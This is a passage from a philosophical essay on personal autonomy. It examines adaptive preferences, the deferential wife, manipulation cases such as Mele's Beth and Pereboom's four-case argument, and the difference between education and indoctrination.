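Most of these experiments test whether other people can change what someone wants or does. Evidence that they can doesn't show that the person needed them in order to change, just as a child may learn to swim from her aunt even though she could have taught herself.

The evidence for developmental dependence is mixed. *The roots of human altruism* (2008) reports that infants of 14 to 18 months help people without reward, and that chimpanzees sometimes do too. So rewards probably don't create the first desire to help. Social experience becomes more important later, as children deal with a wider range of people. But even a 14-month-old has spent her whole life in other people's care, so her helpfulness doesn't show what she would have been like without that care.

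The marshmallow studies suggest that a child's view of what is worth doing can shift within minutes when she hears about other children. This makes it plausible that children learn much of what they endorse from the people around them. To show that they couldn't learn it any other way, researchers would have to raise some children alone, which would be unethical.

Sustaining dependence is easier to test. Researchers could take people who already have the desires they endorse and randomly withdraw company or encouragement from some of them. The trials of twelve-step facilitation instead added encouragement for people who were struggling. They make it likely that some people need company to keep acting on a desire they endorse, but they don't show that everyone does. Some of the smokers in Mindanao were still abstinent six months after the bank's visits had stopped. There is less evidence on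 whether people need company to keep endorsing the desire, because few studies have tested this.

Constitutive dependence is a different kind of claim, and better experiments of this sort wouldn't establish it. Suppose researchers kept a hundred former smokers away from all company, and after a year none of them could form a view about which desires they wanted to be moved by. This would be strong evidence that people need company to keep that ability. It wouldn't show that company is part of what the ability is, just as a plant's need for rain doesn't make rain part of the plant.

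To get any result, the researchers would need a way to tell whether someone endorses a desire. If they defined endorsement without mentioning other people, the experiment could show only that isolation causes people to lose the ability to endorse their desires. If their definition required the actual company of others, it would rule out endorsing a desire alone, whatever the experiment found.

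## What if the shared practices are themselves harmful?

People who learn from others to want what is good have to trust their teachers before they can judge for themselves, as Burnyeat's learner and MacIntyre's beginner at baseball do. If the teachers are wrong, the learner can't yet tell. Example, praise and correction could teach a girl that she should share her toys, but they could also teach her that her brother's wishes matter more than hers.

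Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), discusses John Stuart Mill's view that men had used education to keep women subordinate. According to Mill, the masters of other slaves relied on fear, but men wanted women's affection as well as their obedience, so they brought women up to believe that the ideal female character was submissive. If Mill was right, the process that teaches people to desire the good can also teach them to endorse their own subordination.

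### The deferential wife

The standard example is the Deferential Wife in Thomas Hill's *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and moves to a new city for his job. He does not defer to her in return. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is glad and proud to serve him.

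In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett adds that we should imagine the husband in Hill's example doesn't threaten his wife, a divorce wouldn't ruin her, and she isn't just making the best of bad options. He admits this is unrealistic. Many women accept unequal marriages because the alternatives are worse, much as someone hands her purse to a mugger. Their problem is their circumstances, whereas any problem with the wife in Hill's example is in her own values.

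The deferential wife seems to endorse her deference on any of the main accounts. She wants her desire to serve her husband to move her to act, she values serving him, and she has no wish to change. Garnett argues that theories of this type can't exclude her, because human psychology is so flexible that a person could endorse almost any desire.

Hill thought she lacked self-respect. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, he explains that a person can lack it by being unaware of their equal basic rights or by valuing them too little. This would be a mistake about what is good, and she could make it while fully endorsing her deference.

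For Garnett, the problem is what the wife treats as a reason. If her husband wants her to buy a green dress, she buys it for that reason, and she would buy a red one if he changed his mind. A robber's victim is in a similar position because she has to do whatever he wants, but her only reason to do it is his threat.

Following expert advice is different from deferring completely. If a patient discovers that her doctor prescribed one medicine out of spite but thinks another would be better for her, she will take the other one if she trusts the doctor's judgment. Love is different too, because a woman devoted to her husband's interests might refuse to buy him cigarettes. Two people can be devoted to each other's interests, but they can't both defer completely, because each would have to wait to find out what the other wanted.

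Garnett concludes that Hill's wife may choose her way of life autonomously, but that the life she chooses is less autonomous. We can draw a similar distinction between her desires. Her desire to defer may be fully her own, but her desires for the green dress and the new city last only as long as her husband's do, and she endorses them only because they are his.

### Sour grapes

People can also come to accept a bad situation by ceasing to want anything better. The political theorist Jon Elster called the result an adaptive preference, and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preference has changed without his noticing, to spare him frustration. He hasn't learned anything about grapes or deliberately trained himself not to want them.

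Nussbaum thinks Elster's definition covers too much. Children who want to fly like birds soon stop wanting to, and she herself gave up hoping to be the best opera singer in the world. These changes resemble the fox's, but people are usually better off for them. We object when people stop wanting things they have a right to, such as safety or equal pay. To pick out the harmful cases, then, we need to know what is good for people as well as how their preferences changed.

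The definition also leaves out people who never wanted what they lack. The economist Amartya Sen pointed to women who have been used to deprivation all their lives. He cited a survey made near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine, in which 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition.

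Nussbaum describes an Indian woman called Vasanti, who stayed for years with a husband who abused her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but she also thought women had to put up with it. She had no idea that it violated her rights. She eventually left him, and now helps other women report abuse to the police. Another woman, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln, where she did heavier work than the men for less pay and saw nothing wrong with this.

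Vasanti is a common example of adaptive preference, but she is not much like the deferential wife in Hill's example. Vasanti wanted the violence to end, and she was resigned to it rather than glad and proud to bear it. Frankfurt's later account makes this difference hard to draw, because he allowed that people may identify with their desires in weary resignation. If Vasanti had no interest in changing her desire to stay, she might count as endorsing it. That seems wrong, which is a further reason to doubt that satisfaction is enough for endorsement.

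### Whose preference is it?

Philosophers of autonomy disagree about such cases. In procedural theories, such as Marilyn Friedman's, autonomy depends only on how a person reflects. Substantive theories add requirements about values, and the strong versions exclude some preferences because of their content.

| View | What autonomy depends on | Likely verdict on Hill's wife | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
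| Friedman | Whether her choice reflects what she cares about most deeply | Autonomous, but less so than a woman who rejects subservience | Her upbringing may have shaped how she reflects |
| Strong substantive views | Whether the content of her preference is acceptable | Not autonomous | Governing oneself becomes hard to tell from choosing well |
| Westlund | Whether she is ready to answer for her commitment | Almost certainly not autonomous | A confident defender of her own subordination can pass |
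| Oshana | Whether she has actual power over her life | Not autonomous | It may seem disrespectful to women who accept their position |
| Khader | Her own capacity to judge and choose, whether or not she chooses well | Possibly autonomous, even if her preference is bad for her | Someone must still decide what is bad for her |

Friedman accepts that a woman may autonomously stay with a violent husband if her religious beliefs about marriage are what she really cares about. She adds that reflection is less reliable under such pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from Benson to show why critics want more than reflection. A successful eighteen-year-old student feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money on her appearance. She could think carefully about this and still decide to try harder, because she would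 be judging herself by the fashion industry's standards.

Defenders of a strong substantive theory can deny that her preference is autonomous, but Garnett thinks they must explain what this has to do with governing oneself. If a man believes he should sell himself into servitude tomorrow, he may soon stop governing himself, but that doesn't mean he isn't governing himself today.

Oshana holds that the wife in Hill's example lacks autonomy because she is subservient, no matter what she wants, and that a prisoner released into a free life is autonomous even if he longs to go back. Oshana also describes a "Taliban Woman" who can't support herself, has no legal custody of her children, and can travel only with a male relative's permission. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* notes that Oshana and Westlund reached conflicting conclusions about such a woman. But her lack of power,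 like that of Oshana's enslaved man, doesn't settle whether she endorses her situation.

In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader objects to substantive theories and theories like Oshana's because of how people use the idea of autonomy. We usually defer to people's decisions about their own lives because we think the decisions are theirs. If oppression makes people less autonomous by definition, officials have less reason to listen to the people it harms. Suppose a teenage girl leaves school to marry because there are no decent jobs for girls who finish. An official who thinks the choice isn't really hers may not ask why she made it, and may take away her only way out of poverty.

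Khader also compares a girl who has learned that women shouldn't earn money with a boy who has learned that men should. Both learned their views in the same way, so it would be strange if only the boy's view were his own.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book, Khader still wants public institutions to encourage oppressed people to flourish without denying their agency or autonomy. This requires some account of flourishing, and the people who apply it may be wrong. But strong substantive theories also require a judgment about which preferences are bad, and under those theories the bad preferences don't count as the person's own. Khader's approach better fits the distinction between endorsing a desire and desiring the good, because the wife in Hill's example can be wrong about what is worth wanting and still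 mean it when she says she wants to serve.

### Outsiders' mistakes

The philosopher Uma Narayan (2002) thinks that Western feminists often misjudge women elsewhere. *Minds of Their Own* describes two caricatures of these women. The "prisoner of patriarchy" follows her culture's rules only because others force her to, and the "dupe of patriarchy" accepts those rules completely.

The Pirzada women she discusses, who belong to a Sufi Muslim community in India, fit neither description. They veil in public, but complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains, and joke that they look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their education, and call themselves "frogs in a well". Yet for many of them the burqa is part of who they are, and they would feel uncomfortable without it. It also lets a woman tell her husband she is going to the bazaar and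 go to the cinema instead, because he won't recognise her if he passes her in the street.

Narayan says that women who veil choose a "bundle of elements" that they can't take apart. A woman may endorse her wish to be modest and resent the heat of the veil, but she can only accept or refuse the whole practice. An outsider who sees her veil can't tell which parts she endorses.

Narayan opposes state bans on practices like veiling. She asks readers to imagine police chasing women who wear makeup and manhandling them while they scrub it off. She would rather give women more options through education and employment, and protect them from outright coercion. She thinks that if a normal adult makes a choice without coercion from others, the state should not use coercion to override it.

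Narayan's examples leave open the possibility that some women resemble Hill's wife. But she suggests that people may see oppression more clearly when it is blatant than when it is subtle. If so, Benson's student may understand her beauty routine less well than a Pirzada woman understands her veil.

### Where dissenters get their standards

People who learn from a practice how to judge their desires may seem unable ever to reject that practice. Huckleberry Finn, for example, knew no standard by which helping Jim was right.

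MacIntyre replies in *After Virtue* that a living tradition is partly an argument, carried on over generations, about what its own goods are. If a nurse's colleagues taught her that patients' comfort comes first, she can use that standard to criticise them when they tie confused patients to their beds.

MacIntyre's career shows that such criticism can lead someone to leave a tradition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he began as a Marxist, and in the late 1950s he tried to develop a Marxist ethics that could justify condemning Stalinism. The attempt eventually led him to reject Marxism.

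The reply works less well when a practice has no good standard. A young bullfighter who comes to think bullfighting is cruel gets little help from asking what makes a good bullfight. But he may have learned on his grandmother's farm to care about animals. Watson thought that people can reject any one of their values by relying on their other values. People can reject a practice in the same way, by relying on what they learned elsewhere.

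A dissenter may also start with a feeling that she can't yet justify. Vasanti hated the abuse and knew something was wrong long before she learned to call it a violation of her rights. But not everyone has such a feeling to start from. Jayamma had no such complaint, and the wife in Hill's example is happy.

### The man who scheduled the trains

MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, imagines a railway official called J, whose schooling taught him that a good person does his assigned duties and doesn't meddle in other people's. Early in his career, J was mildly curious about what his trains carried, but his superiors told him firmly to take no interest, and he got into the habit of not noticing. He kept this habit when the freight was munitions and the passengers were Jews on their way to extermination camps. When people questioned him later, he said sincerely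 that he hadn't known, and that it was not for someone in his position to know.

J was proud of living this way, and the people around him shared his standards, but MacIntyre still holds him responsible for his ignorance. No job settles every question about how to do it. Even a ticket-seller has to choose whether to be cheerful or sullen, and may then wonder what standard to use. Such questions lead beyond the job, so people have to discipline themselves to stop asking them. J's superiors encouraged him to stop, but they couldn't have formed the habit for him.

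This verdict is in some tension with the rest of MacIntyre's argument. He thinks people can question established standards only if they have some part of life, such as a family, workplace or church, where such questioning is normal. If J had none, it seems harsh to blame him for not questioning the standards he lived by. The best evidence against J is his early curiosity, because it shows that he had begun to ask. We might judge him differently if his upbringing had left him unable to wonder, as JoJo's upbringing left JoJo unable to see what was wrong with torture.

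### Exit, other memberships and criticism

These cases give us reason to want people to be able to leave a practice. Elster argued that if someone wants to do something and is free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the want. A woman who wants to stay in her marriage although she could leave is therefore less likely to have dismissed other lives just because they were out of reach. But lifelong habits may persist even when people gain new options, and the wife in Hill's example stays although she could leave.

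Belonging to several groups can help, as it helps the bullfighter, but only if people can bring what they learn in one group into another. J was also a father and the treasurer of his sports club, and it made no difference. MacIntyre took part in a study in the 1970s which found that American power company executives gave different answers to much the same questions depending on whether they answered as executives, parents or citizens, and they seemed not to notice. As executives they couldn't seriously consider reducing the amount of power people used, although as consumers or citizens they could.

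Open criticism also matters less if nobody has to act on it. MacIntyre observes that some societies, including our own, have an approved role for the "Angry Young Person", whose protests follow a routine and threaten nothing. He wants criticism to take place where people make decisions, and to be able to change what they do.

None of this can replace a person's own judgment. A woman who is free to leave still has to decide whether she should, and someone who hears two conflicting standards has to choose between them. MacIntyre says that a moral agent must sometimes be able to act on her own judgment against almost everyone else's. He also thinks she is entitled to such confidence in her judgment only if she has let reliable people criticise it.

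These two claims are compatible, because the people who help her test her judgment don't have to belong to the practice she rejects. But she has to judge who is reliable, and MacIntyre admits that some people would only strengthen her errors. Even if one of J's children had asked him what the trains were carrying, he would have had to decide whether to find out.

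## Can values that someone else has instilled be one's own?

J's superiors encouraged him not to notice what his trains carried, but he formed the habit himself, over years. In principle, someone could give a person new values without her taking any part in forming them. The philosopher Alfred Mele has used imaginary cases of this kind since the 1990s to test Frankfurt's view that people make a desire their own by identifying with it.

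### Beth

*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) retells the best-known case. At school, Beth thought she was self-centred, petty and somewhat cruel. She worked for several years to become kinder, and succeeded. As a boy, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but sometimes felt guilty about it, so he set out to enjoy it wholeheartedly, and he succeeded too.

One night, while Beth is asleep, a team of psychologists erases her values and gives her Chuck's, but leaves her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She has never liked him, but the desire surprises her. She thinks it over and finds that it fits everything she now values. She has no reservations about the desire, wants it to move her, and kills George.

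By Frankfurt's 1971 test, the desire is Beth's own. She may even have free will, because unlike the willing addict, she could presumably have had a different will if she had wanted one. Watson would have to agree that she endorses the desire, since it accords with the values she would now state in a calm moment. Yet many readers feel that the desire belongs more to Chuck or the psychologists than to her.

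Frankfurt accepted that such a desire could be a person's own. In a 2002 reply that Cyr quotes, he wrote that a manipulator may give someone a new character, and that she is then morally responsible for the actions that result from it. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it does not matter whether these are natural forces or other people's designs. But he held that a person's desires are not really hers unless they are fairly well integrated with the rest of her mind, a requirement that Mele (2025) also quotes in *Moral Responsibility*.

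This requirement has the odd result that the more thorough the manipulation, the more easily the desires it produces meet the requirement. If the psychologists had given Beth only the desire to kill George, it would have clashed with her kindness and she would have disowned it. Because they also replaced everything in her that would have conflicted with the desire, it counts as hers.

In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) argues that we could still reasonably blame Beth. If she maliciously injures someone, she shows him ill will, and how she acquired it doesn't make it less malicious. Talbert acknowledges that a critic could deny that the ill will is really Beth's. So his argument can't settle whether implanted values are one's own, because it depends on the answer.

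Bratman's idea that policies represent where a person stands because they connect her life over time may partly explain our unease about Beth. On her first morning with her new values, she remembers years of trying to be kind, and none of her earlier plans make sense in light of those values. If she lived by them for ten years, this would change, and they might become more her own. But time might not be enough, because nothing in her would ever prompt her to reconsider them.

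### Asking how the desire arose

In 1991, John Christman proposed that whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire depends on its history. Mele quotes his conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. It must be true that the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

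Beth slept through the change. If she had been awake she would have fought it, so her desire to kill George fails the test. But this verdict depends on asking Beth as she was before the change. If someone tells her the next day what the psychologists did, she will probably be grateful to them for removing her scruples. She can still reflect well, so the conditions on reflection don't obviously exclude her gratitude.

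An ordinary child presents the opposite difficulty. A three-year-old boy may scream when his father makes him give back his sister's doll. To the extent that he attends to what is happening, he is resisting the development of a concern for fairness. If his protest counted, his fairness at thirty would not be his own. We could instead ask him at thirty what he thinks of his upbringing, but he would judge it by the values it gave him, much as Beth judges the psychologists.

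Mele looks at how a person's values changed rather than at what she thinks of the change. People normally have the capacity to assess their values and decide whether to keep them. A process bypasses this capacity if it changes someone's values without engaging it. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, attributes to Mele the view that a value is not authentically a person's own if she is compelled to have it. On this view, she is compelled if a bypassing process that she did not arrange leaves her practically unable to give the value up.

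Bypassing alone doesn't take away responsibility. De Marco recounts Mele's case of Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months. Someone flashes subliminal messages that, about once a day, give Carl an urge to snack. He can resist these urges, and he gives in about 5% of the time. He is no less responsible for eating these snacks than if the urges had arisen in the usual way.

Mele's condition for excusing someone is therefore much narrower. Beth is not responsible for killing George because four things are true of her:

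- For years, her values left no room even for a desire to kill.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, suddenly reversed them.
- As a result, either she could not bring herself to do anything else, or only her implanted values gave her the ability to.

The condition doesn't apply to a small child learning to share, because she has no long-standing values for anyone to reverse. Mele separates Beth from the child more clearly than Christman does. But he says only what disqualifies a value, not what makes the child's values her own.

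Mele deliberately requires only that a responsible person lack a history like Beth's, not that she have any particular history. One of his reasons comes from a thought experiment about Athena, a woman who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. Mele doesn't know whether such a person is possible, but if she is, he sees no reason why her values couldn't be her own from the first moment.

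### Pereboom's four cases

The philosopher Derk Pereboom used cases of manipulation to argue for a much broader conclusion. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists, including Frankfurt, think people could be free and responsible even if determinism were true.

*Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* (Moore, 2024) sets out Pereboom's argument about Professor Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons. In each of the argument's cases, Plum wants to kill White, endorses this desire, and could respond to reasons against it.

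1. Just before Plum starts to deliberate, a neuroscientist presses a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. This leads him to decide to kill White.
2. The neuroscientist creates Plum and programs him as a baby, so that thirty years later he will reason selfishly enough to kill White.
3. Nobody interferes with Plum's brain, but his community trains him so rigorously that he grows up to reason in this way.
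4. Plum has an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world. His genes and surroundings lead him to the same decision.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in case 1, and that nothing changes between one case and the next that could make him responsible. In all four, causes beyond his control determine what he does. Pereboom concludes that if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything. *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains that he uses "responsible" in a demanding sense, in which Plum would have to deserve blame just because of what he did, and not because blaming him would have good effects.

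Many compatibilists reply that the early cases differ from ordinary life. In Pereboom's original case 1, neuroscientists produced Plum's every state from moment to moment, and critics objected that this undermined his agency. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, concludes that Pereboom's argument is untenable and that compatibilism survives it. Pereboom revised the case so that the neuroscientists intervene by pressing a button once, but the dispute has continued. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) again locates the difference in case 1, arguing that direct manipulation undermines the ability to act intentionally at all.

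Other critics say that Plum's character in case 1 has no history, or that the presence of a manipulator is what matters. Moore describes how easily a defender of the argument can adjust the cases. Case 2 already gives Plum thirty years of history, and an electromagnetic field could replace the neuroscientist. If someone objects that Plum is the only victim, we can imagine billions of manipulators with one victim each.

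McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, resists the judgment that a manipulated person is not responsible. He starts from case 4, where Plum can feel remorse or pride and has grown up like any other psychologically healthy person. If Plum is responsible there, and the differences between the cases don't matter, he is responsible in all of them.

Moore answers with a case in which a scientist first makes Plum's arm shoot White, although Plum has no desire to kill him. Even McKenna's side would agree that Plum is not responsible for this. The scientist then intervenes further and further back along the chain of causes, until he is manipulating Plum's brain. Moore thinks that Plum is still not responsible. But once the scientist's influence reaches what Plum wants, Plum means to shoot, whereas before he could watch his own arm in horror. This intention may not be enough for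 him to deserve blame, but it distinguishes an act he endorses from a mere movement of his arm.

The four cases therefore bear more on blame than on ownership. Pereboom stipulates that Plum endorses his desire in all of them. Someone could accept that nobody ever deserves blame and still think that a woman's lifelong honesty is her own in a way that a hypnotist's suggestion is not. The argument would undermine that view only if owning a value required control over everything that led to it, and nobody has that much control over any of their values.

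### Does it matter whether someone intended the change?

Some philosophers think the important difference between cases 3 and 4 is that other people are trying to make Plum selfish in case 3, while nobody is in case 4. As De Marco and Cyr (2024) explain in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, Robyn Waller holds that a person deserves less blame or praise for an act if someone else intended her to do it and intervened to bring it about.

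Waller can explain a case that Mele's condition doesn't cover. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she creates a zygote that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie develops normally, and nothing bypasses his capacity to assess his values. Many people still think he is not fully responsible for what Diana planned.

The obvious way to test whether the manipulator matters is to remove the manipulator from the case. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a very kind woman who kills her neighbour after an electromagnetic storm reverses her values overnight. Mele similarly supposes that a brain tumour, rather than a manipulator, changed Beth, and he expects nearly everyone who excused her before to excuse her again. De Marco and Cyr also imagine psychologists who go to the wrong address and operate on a woman they never meant to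 change. She then kills her neighbour, which nobody had intended. It would be strange if her new values were more her own than Beth's are just because the psychologists operated on her by mistake.

The philosopher Xiaofei Liu argues that the presence of a manipulator matters to responsibility, using the case of a machine that nobody designed or controls. Plum grows up surrounded by the machine's random radio signals, which happen to give him the character and reasoning of an ordinary person, and he kills White. Liu argues that the machine is just another natural cause, so Plum is as responsible for the killing as anyone else would be in a deterministic world.

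De Marco replies that it depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly reverse values that Plum has held for years, so that killing White attracts him for the first time, he is in Natalie's position, unlike ordinary people. If they have been only one influence among many since his birth, and he has been able to think about the results, they seem no worse than the climate he grew up in.

De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view has to accept something counterintuitive. This may be partly because these cases combine two complaints. Beth and Natalie have undergone the same change and are equally unlikely to question it, so if Beth's new values are not her own, neither are Natalie's. But Beth can also complain that other people took control of her. Ernie could make that complaint about Diana even if his values are as much his own as anyone's.

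### Everyone's first values

The best support for Frankfurt's view is that nobody chooses their first values. Cyr argues, much as Wolf did about self-creation, that if people ever act freely, their first free acts must come from a character they had no control over. An unchosen character therefore can't rule out freedom, so Beth may act freely too. Cyr thinks that Beth is less free than someone who shaped her own character, but that people can become freer as they assess and change the character they started with.

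He illustrates this with Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Brain damage has left the narrator, Mark, unable to enjoy anything, and he receives an implant based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first he likes almost everything, but then he gets software that lets him set how much he enjoys each thing. He chooses to crave fruit instead of junk food, and to fall in love with a woman who comes into the bookshop where he works. He worries that this love is artificial, but decides that everyone has to make a life out of what others have left them. Cyr similarly says that an artificial intelligence that met Frankfurt's conditions would not be less free just because someone had programmed it.

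But unlike a child, whose first values don't displace any others, Beth already had values that she had worked for and stood behind, and the psychologists destroyed them. Cyr's argument shows that an unchosen origin doesn't stop a value from being one's own, but not that a value is equally one's own when someone else has substituted it for a value one endorsed.

Mele applies this thought to children. Mickey is a very nice little boy who is just becoming responsible for his actions. Overnight, manipulators give him the values of a little rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him. Mickey was not yet responsible for his old values, but he had learned from the consequences of his behaviour and so had some control over what he was like. Without the manipulators, he would probably not have done the unkind thing.

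McKenna disagrees. He thinks a child's starting values are just a matter of luck, so it can't matter how the child got them. Their content can matter, though, because some values are so objectionable that they impair a child's moral agency. JoJo's father may have given him values like that.

Mele seems right that even small children contribute something to their own values. A boy who learns to be gentle with a cat learns it partly from how the cat responds to him. But their contribution is small at first, and older children may feel that it was never large enough.

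Mortimer (2025), in *Becoming authentic*, describes Hana, a girl in her late teens whose parents and community have always controlled her. When she reflects on what seem to be her deepest values, they feel like something others have foisted on her. She could go abroad or to college. But if she relies on her present values to choose, her upbringing will still be directing her, and ignoring them seems no better. Mortimer finds a paradox here. To act authentically, a person needs an authentic self, but she can have one only if she has already acted authentically.

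Mortimer answers that the self consists partly of other people, so it is a "we" and not just an "I". On this view, Hana's values may be her own, because they express a self that includes the people who raised her. If they are not her own, she can talk through her options with friends and people she trusts, then make the final decision herself.

This would make Hana constitutively dependent on actual people, which the castaway's case gave us reason to doubt. It also fits Hana's complaint badly. If her parents are part of her self, it is hard to say what was wrong with their controlling her. We would also need to explain why the psychologists are not part of Beth. Talking to friends is good advice even if they are separate people.

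Hana may not need such a radical solution. She can use some of her values to question others, as Watson suggested. If her parents taught her to be honest, she can ask honestly whether she believes what they told her about marriage. Her unease suggests that she has already started. Beth feels no such unease, because the psychologists left her no values she could use to question the ones they gave her.

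### Education and indoctrination

If parents can't avoid instilling values, it matters how they do it. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers judge a child's education by its effect on the adult she becomes. Flummer (2016), in *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Ownership*, quotes Haji's statement that a child's first values are at most "relationally authentic", meaning authentic only insofar as they don't undermine her responsibility for what she does later. A father who teaches his daughter to tell the truth gives her a value that she can later explain, apply and revise. If he beats her until she can't consider disagreeing with him, he damages her ability to answer for her actions.

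Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, asks how far a teacher's will controls the adult the student becomes. For him, being free means not being subject to foreign wills. Another person's will is not foreign to someone who could understand what that person intends to get her to do, and how, and who would not reject it. For example, a smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit is not subject to a foreign will, although hypnosis is not rational persuasion. A foreign will controls someone more the more strongly she rejects it, the more likely it makes the intended act, and the more specific the intention is.

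Garnett compares two imaginary schools. Indoctrination High teaches beliefs and values as a rigid system that no evidence can change. Enlightened College teaches its views as provisional, and trains its pupils to criticise them and to want to do so. Both schools intend their pupils to believe what is true, but Indoctrination High has already decided what that is, so its intention is more specific. Its graduates will almost certainly still act on what they learned there decades later. Teachers at Enlightened College can't predict what their pupils will eventually conclude, so they have much less control over those pupils. Garnett accepts that they have some control, because he thinks a good life requires sufficient but not complete independence from other people's wills.

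In practice, Garnett's account will usually favour the same schools as Haji and Cuypers's. The two would differ over a teacher with Diana's powers who brought up open-minded pupils but foresaw and intended every conclusion they would reach. Garnett would consider these pupils as unfree as the graduates of Indoctrination High. But the pupils could examine their values and answer for what they did, which seems to be all that Haji and Cuypers require.

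The two accounts would also disagree about a boy whose values became rigid by accident, perhaps because everyone in his village had read the same book and nobody thought to question it. No foreign will controls him, but he is no better able to examine his values than a graduate of Indoctrination High. Haji and Cuypers's test therefore seems to bear more on whether a value is one's own, and Garnett's on whether someone else controls one's life.

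Garnett's account also implies that giving someone good arguments can be a form of control. A religious fundamentalist may care more about keeping his faith than about following the evidence. Anyone who forces him to listen to arguments against his faith subjects him to a foreign will, even if the arguments are sound.

### What parents and teachers can do

These cases give parents a reason to care about what their daughter learns along with a value, but not a reason to avoid instilling values. If they taught her none, she would pick up her values from other people or by chance, and those values would be no more her own.

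Suppose two mothers want their sons to be honest all their lives. Ruth makes lying so frightening that her son never dares to think about it. Clara explains why honesty matters, admits that it may lose her son friends, and lets him argue with her. Ruth's son may be reliably honest, but his mother has secured only his desire to be honest, not his ability to endorse that desire. If he ever needs to lie to protect someone from a murderer, he will find it hard even to consider lying.

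Clara takes a greater risk, because her son could decide that honesty isn't worth it. If he stays honest, it will be partly because he has answered his own objections to honesty, so he is less likely to abandon it when a friend raises one of them. Self-determination theory also supports her method over Ruth's.

As Aristotle saw, early training has to begin before a child can understand the reasons for it. Parents who tell a two-year-old to share without discussing justice bypass little, because she has little capacity to assess her values. But as she becomes able to ask why, they need to let her ask and to take seriously the possibility that she has found something wrong with what they taught her.

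Teachers of older pupils have to be more careful, because a fifteen-year-old already has values that he stands behind. A teacher who wants to change them in some ways resembles Beth's psychologists more than a nursery teacher does. She can avoid doing what they did by appealing to his own judgment, for example by showing him that his contempt for a classmate conflicts with the loyalty he admires in his friends. This will probably take longer than shaming him in front of the class, and it may not work.

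Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a school leaves its pupils free to disagree. A school may encourage criticism of everything except one doctrine, and its pupils may be open-minded about every other subject. It would help to know whether any former pupils have come to reject that doctrine, and how the school treats them now.

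## What protects endorsed values from manipulation?

Schools have years to shape their pupils, and Beth's psychologists could replace her values overnight. Most manipulators have neither advantage and must work with the values a person already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls wholesale reprogramming like Beth's "global manipulation" and contrasts it with ordinary manipulation. In its main example of the ordinary kind, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and won't use force. He could sulk until she gives in, make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will look down on her, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his.

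Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common. Some define manipulation as hidden influence and others as trickery, but neither definition covers nagging, which is done openly. Still others define it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which leaves out tricks. Robert Noggle proposes that a manipulator always gets someone to make a mistake, either by adopting a faulty belief or emotion or by giving in against her better judgment.

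### Working on what someone endorses

Suppose a woman has given up smoking, and a colleague wants company on his cigarette breaks. He could offer her a cigarette when she is tired. If she takes it, she will probably still wish she had acted on her desire to abstain. Or he could keep remarking that people who give up smoking become dull and timid. If she starts to find her caution embarrassing, she may no longer want to act on her desire to abstain. He has then changed what she endorses without changing her craving, and she won't think of her next cigarette as a lapse.

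Manipulation can also help someone act on a desire she endorses. In another version of the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. It would still have been better for him to find another way, but his manipulation supports her decision.

The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She points out that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that courtship involves a good deal of manipulation that people wouldn't want to do without. The smoker does still choose, but if her colleague can change her view of smoking whenever he wants company, she doesn't hold that view securely.

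### Resistance to other people's wills

Garnett defines autonomy as resistance to being subjected to other people's wills. On his theory, a person's autonomy depends on how hard they would be to control, whether or not anyone is trying.

Garnett distinguishes two ways of getting people to do things. One is to change their options, usually with a threat or an offer. This subjects someone to another person's will only if she couldn't reasonably refuse. A woman can reasonably refuse to lend her brother her car if he says he will be a little disappointed, but perhaps not if he threatens to tell her employer a damaging secret. Garnett leaves open how bad the alternative must be, and whether a timid person's fears make it unreasonable for him to refuse.

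The other way is to change what people want. This doesn't subject someone to a foreign will if she would endorse the influence once she understood it, as with a smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit. But if the hypnotist also secretly plants a desire to buy the hypnotist's book, the smoker is subject to a foreign will in that respect.

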